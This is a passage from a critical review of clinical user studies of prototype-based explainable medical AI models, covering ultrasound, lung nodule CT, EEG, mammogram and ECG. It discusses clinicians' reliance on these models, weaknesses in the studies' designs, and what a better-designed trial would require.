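| 196 | 6 | 18 | 12 | Over-reliance |

When the true age is 201 days, the clinician's estimate improves by four days but still counts as over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues intend this, because they want to judge whether following the model was justified, not whether it happened to help. The category also ignores how far the clinician moved, so both it and the weight of advice are needed. With a true age of 210 days, changing the estimate from 190 to 191 would count as appropriate reliance, although the weight of advice would be only 0.04.

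The average weight of advice was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with prototypes. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates with predictions and 69.2% with prototypes. Neither difference was significant. In the last stage, clinicians ignored good advice (under-reliance) about twice as often as they followed bad advice (over-reliance).

### Clinicians who did worse with prototypes

The effect of seeing the prototypes varied widely between clinicians, which the averages do not show. Six became more accurate and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse.

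Some of these changes seem to come from how much a clinician used the model. Before seeing the prototypes, one clinician gave estimates within the model's range for 49% of images. Afterwards this rose to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. This clinician said that seeing which area of the image the model used made them trust it more. Another clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The prototypes had made this clinician "lose interest in what the algorithm thought", so they stopped revealing its predictions. Two clinicians who had agreed with the model on every image continued to do so, and their errors barely changed.

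These people used the explanation mainly to decide whether to accept or reject the model as a whole. That is useful only if it leads them to judge the model correctly, and the clinician who lost interest misjudged it.

Several participants could not see the resemblance. One wrote that the heat maps and boxes often had no relation to the test image, and that a box might mark the back of the skull in one picture and the forehead in another. If the boxes came from ProtoPNet's usual method of stretching a coarse grid over the image, some may have been misplaced, as Xu-Darme and colleagues found for images of birds and cars. Clinicians who rejected a comparison because of a misplaced box would have been judging a different region from the one the network compared.

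Nicolson and colleagues tested whether 47 factors, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. No factor measured before stage 3 did. Clinicians who agreed afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those whose errors had fallen, with a correlation of −0.74 between agreement and the change in error. The researchers interpret this as a sign that clinicians knew whether the explanations were helping them. They may be right, but only three of the 47 factors were significant, and about two would be significant by chance alone.

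Some of the variation may also be due to chance. Each clinician completed each stage only once, so it's impossible to tell from the results whether prototypes reliably mislead a given clinician or the clinician just had a bad day.

### Proto-Caps and lung nodules

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, tested prototypes that represent properties radiologists already use. Their model, Proto-Caps, predicts whether a lung nodule on a CT scan is malignant. It first describes the nodule by attributes such as how round it is, how sharp its margin is and whether it has spikes. Each attribute has its own learned prototypes, which the model can show as pictures of typical nodules. It then combines the embeddings of the closest prototypes for all the attributes to make its prediction.

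With this design, unlike with ordinary part-prototypes, the reader knows which property each picture should illustrate. However, it needs training data in which radiologists have scored every attribute.

Six radiologists at a German hospital each assessed 36 nodules. For 12 nodules they saw only the model's malignancy prediction, for 12 they also saw its attribute scores, and for the last 12 they saw the prediction, the scores and the prototypes. Half the predictions in each group were wrong.

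The radiologists were most accurate with both attribute scores and prototype images when the model was right, but least accurate with both when it was wrong. In those cases, they were about as accurate with attribute scores alone as with no explanation. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as they saw more explanation. Adding the prototype images may therefore have made wrong predictions more persuasive.

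The radiologists' opinions gave little warning of this:

| Radiologists who answered "rather yes" | Attribute scores | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Did it help in determining malignancy? | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Did it make the work easier? | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Some clinicians described the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder to check features they might have missed. These benefits are plausible, but when the model is wrong about a nodule, a reminder can also direct attention to the wrong feature. A hospital that asked radiologists only whether the prototypes made their work easier could miss this harm.

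But the evidence for that harm is weak. Each display had only six wrong predictions, and different displays came with different nodules. If the misclassified nodules shown with prototypes happened to be harder to judge, accuracy would have fallen even if the prototypes had no effect. The radiologists also had no patient history and saw a single flat slice instead of the adjustable three-dimensional scan they normally use. Gallée and colleagues suggest that this may have made the radiologists less confident and easier to influence.

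Radiologists saw wrong predictions more often in the trial than they would in practice, since Proto-Caps had an accuracy of 93% in earlier tests. This makes sense in a study of how people respond to errors, but it means the results can't show whether the display would help or harm overall. "Correct" here also means only agreement with other radiologists, who provided the reference ratings of malignancy.

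### Reading EEGs with a prototype model

The largest improvement in accuracy comes from a trial with electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. Hospitals use EEGs to look for seizures and other harmful patterns in intensive care patients, but experts often disagree about how to read them. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype network that sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four related patterns and "other". *NEJM AI* published a later version in May 2024.

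This network builds on IAIA-BL, a model that Barnett, Rudin and others introduced in 2021 to classify breast masses on mammograms. Each IAIA-BL prototype shows part of an image and belongs to a single class. Barnett and colleagues adapted the model's training losses for EEGs, but their new network compares whole recordings instead of parts, and some of its prototypes belong to two classes. These represent recordings that fall between two patterns, such as a seizure and a rhythm that resembles one. The network has 45 prototypes, five for each of the six classes and one for each of the 15 pairs of classes. Every prototype is a real recording that at least 20 experts labelled.

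Eight people completed the trial, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. None was an EEG expert. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. They were randomly assigned to have help either the first or the second time. Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it, and all eight people did better with it.

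Unlike the fixed order in the ultrasound trial, this design partly protects against practice effects. The five people who used the model in the second round gained 27 percentage points on average, and the three who used it in the first round gained 20. Practice might explain part of that difference, but it can't explain why the people who used the model first did worse two weeks later without it.

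The trial does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Participants saw a comparable prototype and a bar chart of class probabilities when they had the model's help, and neither when they didn't. Someone could have reached 71% by reading the bar chart and ignoring the prototype. One participant praised the probabilities, while another said that the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs. These comments don't settle the question, and the trial needed a group that saw only the bar chart to separate the two effects.

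Medical Xpress (2024), which republished a Duke University press release, reports that participants also outperformed people who had used a similar black-box model in an earlier study. That comparison doesn't show that the prototypes helped, because any difference between the two studies' participants, recordings or models could have produced the result.

The recordings may also have made the model look more helpful than it would be on a ward. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and these are probably easier for a model too. The trial therefore provides little evidence about ambiguous recordings, for which a prototype between two classes might be most useful.

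All seven people who answered a follow-up survey felt they had become better at recognising the patterns after using the model. When working without it, the three participants who had already used the model averaged 49%, and the five who hadn't used it yet averaged 46%. With so few people, a difference of three percentage points is hardly evidence that they had learned anything.

### Ratings of prototypes for breast masses and ECGs

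Other researchers have asked people with medical training to judge prototypes rather than use them to make decisions. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), one radiologist rated a ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses. She found them satisfying for 89% of the masses the model classified as malignant but only 50% of those it classified as benign. Prototypes of benign masses may be harder to recognise because they have no striking features, but one radiologist's ratings can't show whether others would agree.

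*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) studied prototypes for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Prototype networks usually learn from labelled data, so their prototypes suit one set of diagnoses. ProtoSSL first learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled ECGs. During this stage, it learns to produce a similar pattern of similarity scores for two recordings of the same patient.

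The method then assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis. It measures how well a prototype separates patients with and without the diagnosis by

$$q = \frac{\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(v_{+} + v_{-})}},$$

where $\bar a_{+}$ and $\bar a_{-}$ are the average similarity scores in the two groups and $v_{+}$ and $v_{-}$ are their variances. If a prototype averages 0.7 in patients with a diagnosis and 0.4 in the others, and both variances are 0.04, $q$ is 1.5. Finally, projection replaces each assigned prototype with a segment of a real ECG from a patient who has the diagnosis.

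Seven final-year medical students compared these prototypes with ones from a network trained on labels from the start. They judged 20 ECGs covering four diagnoses, without knowing which model was which.

| Share of "yes" answers | ProtoSSL | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prototype a good example of the diagnosis? | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Is it a convincing match for the patient's ECG? | 82.9% | 67.9% |

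Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156. With seven students, the test can give a value that low only if all seven favoured the same model's prototypes. The students agreed much less about which individual prototypes were good, with a kappa of 0.29.

ProtoSSL, the model with the preferred prototypes, was slightly less accurate than the network trained with labels. Its average AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient with a diagnosis above one without it, was 0.881, compared with 0.900. Song and colleagues suggest that training with labels favours patterns that separate diagnoses well but aren't the clearest examples of them. Further training with labels raised ProtoSSL's AUROC to 0.911, but the students didn't rate that version, so it is not known whether its prototypes were still as clear.

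The students saw only ECGs that both models had diagnosed correctly. A convincing match is desirable then, but it would be dangerous next to a wrong diagnosis, as the lung nodule trial suggests. The students also weren't asked to diagnose anything, so the study can't show that clearer prototypes lead to better decisions. Experienced cardiologists might judge the prototypes differently, since they may find an unusual case more informative than a textbook one.

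### What a decisive trial would need

The benefit varied widely between people even when everyone improved. In the EEG trial, gains ranged from 11 to 39 percentage points, and the person who gained least had been the most accurate without help. The average in a trial of eight or ten people can easily change if two or three of them are replaced.

In the ultrasound study, the clinicians' changes in error between the last two stages had a standard deviation of about 4.3 days. If prototypes really reduce the error by 1.4 days on average, a trial that compares each clinician with themselves would need roughly 80 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

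All participants should see predictions from the same network, some with prototypes and some without. A further group should see randomly chosen training cases from the predicted class. If random cases help as much as prototypes, the benefit comes from seeing any example of the diagnosis, and the resemblance the network computed adds nothing.

Each case should appear with every display, but for different clinicians, so that a set of hard cases can't make one display look worse. The order of the displays should also vary. Clinicians need practice with the format before the trial starts. None of the ultrasound participants had used heat maps to analyse images before, so some of their confusion might have disappeared after a few weeks.

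The trial needs enough wrong predictions to measure how prototypes affect people when the model is wrong, and it should report the results for those cases separately. The overall effect depends on how often the model is right, as in the dermatology experiment, so an average from a trial where half the predictions are wrong would not apply to a model that is right 93% of the time.

Studies should test clinicians on a task they do regularly, with their usual software and patient information, because clinicians without these may rely on any advice they get. Each clinician should also use each display on several occasions, so that researchers can check whether the same people do worse with prototypes every time. If so, a hospital could let those people turn the prototypes off.
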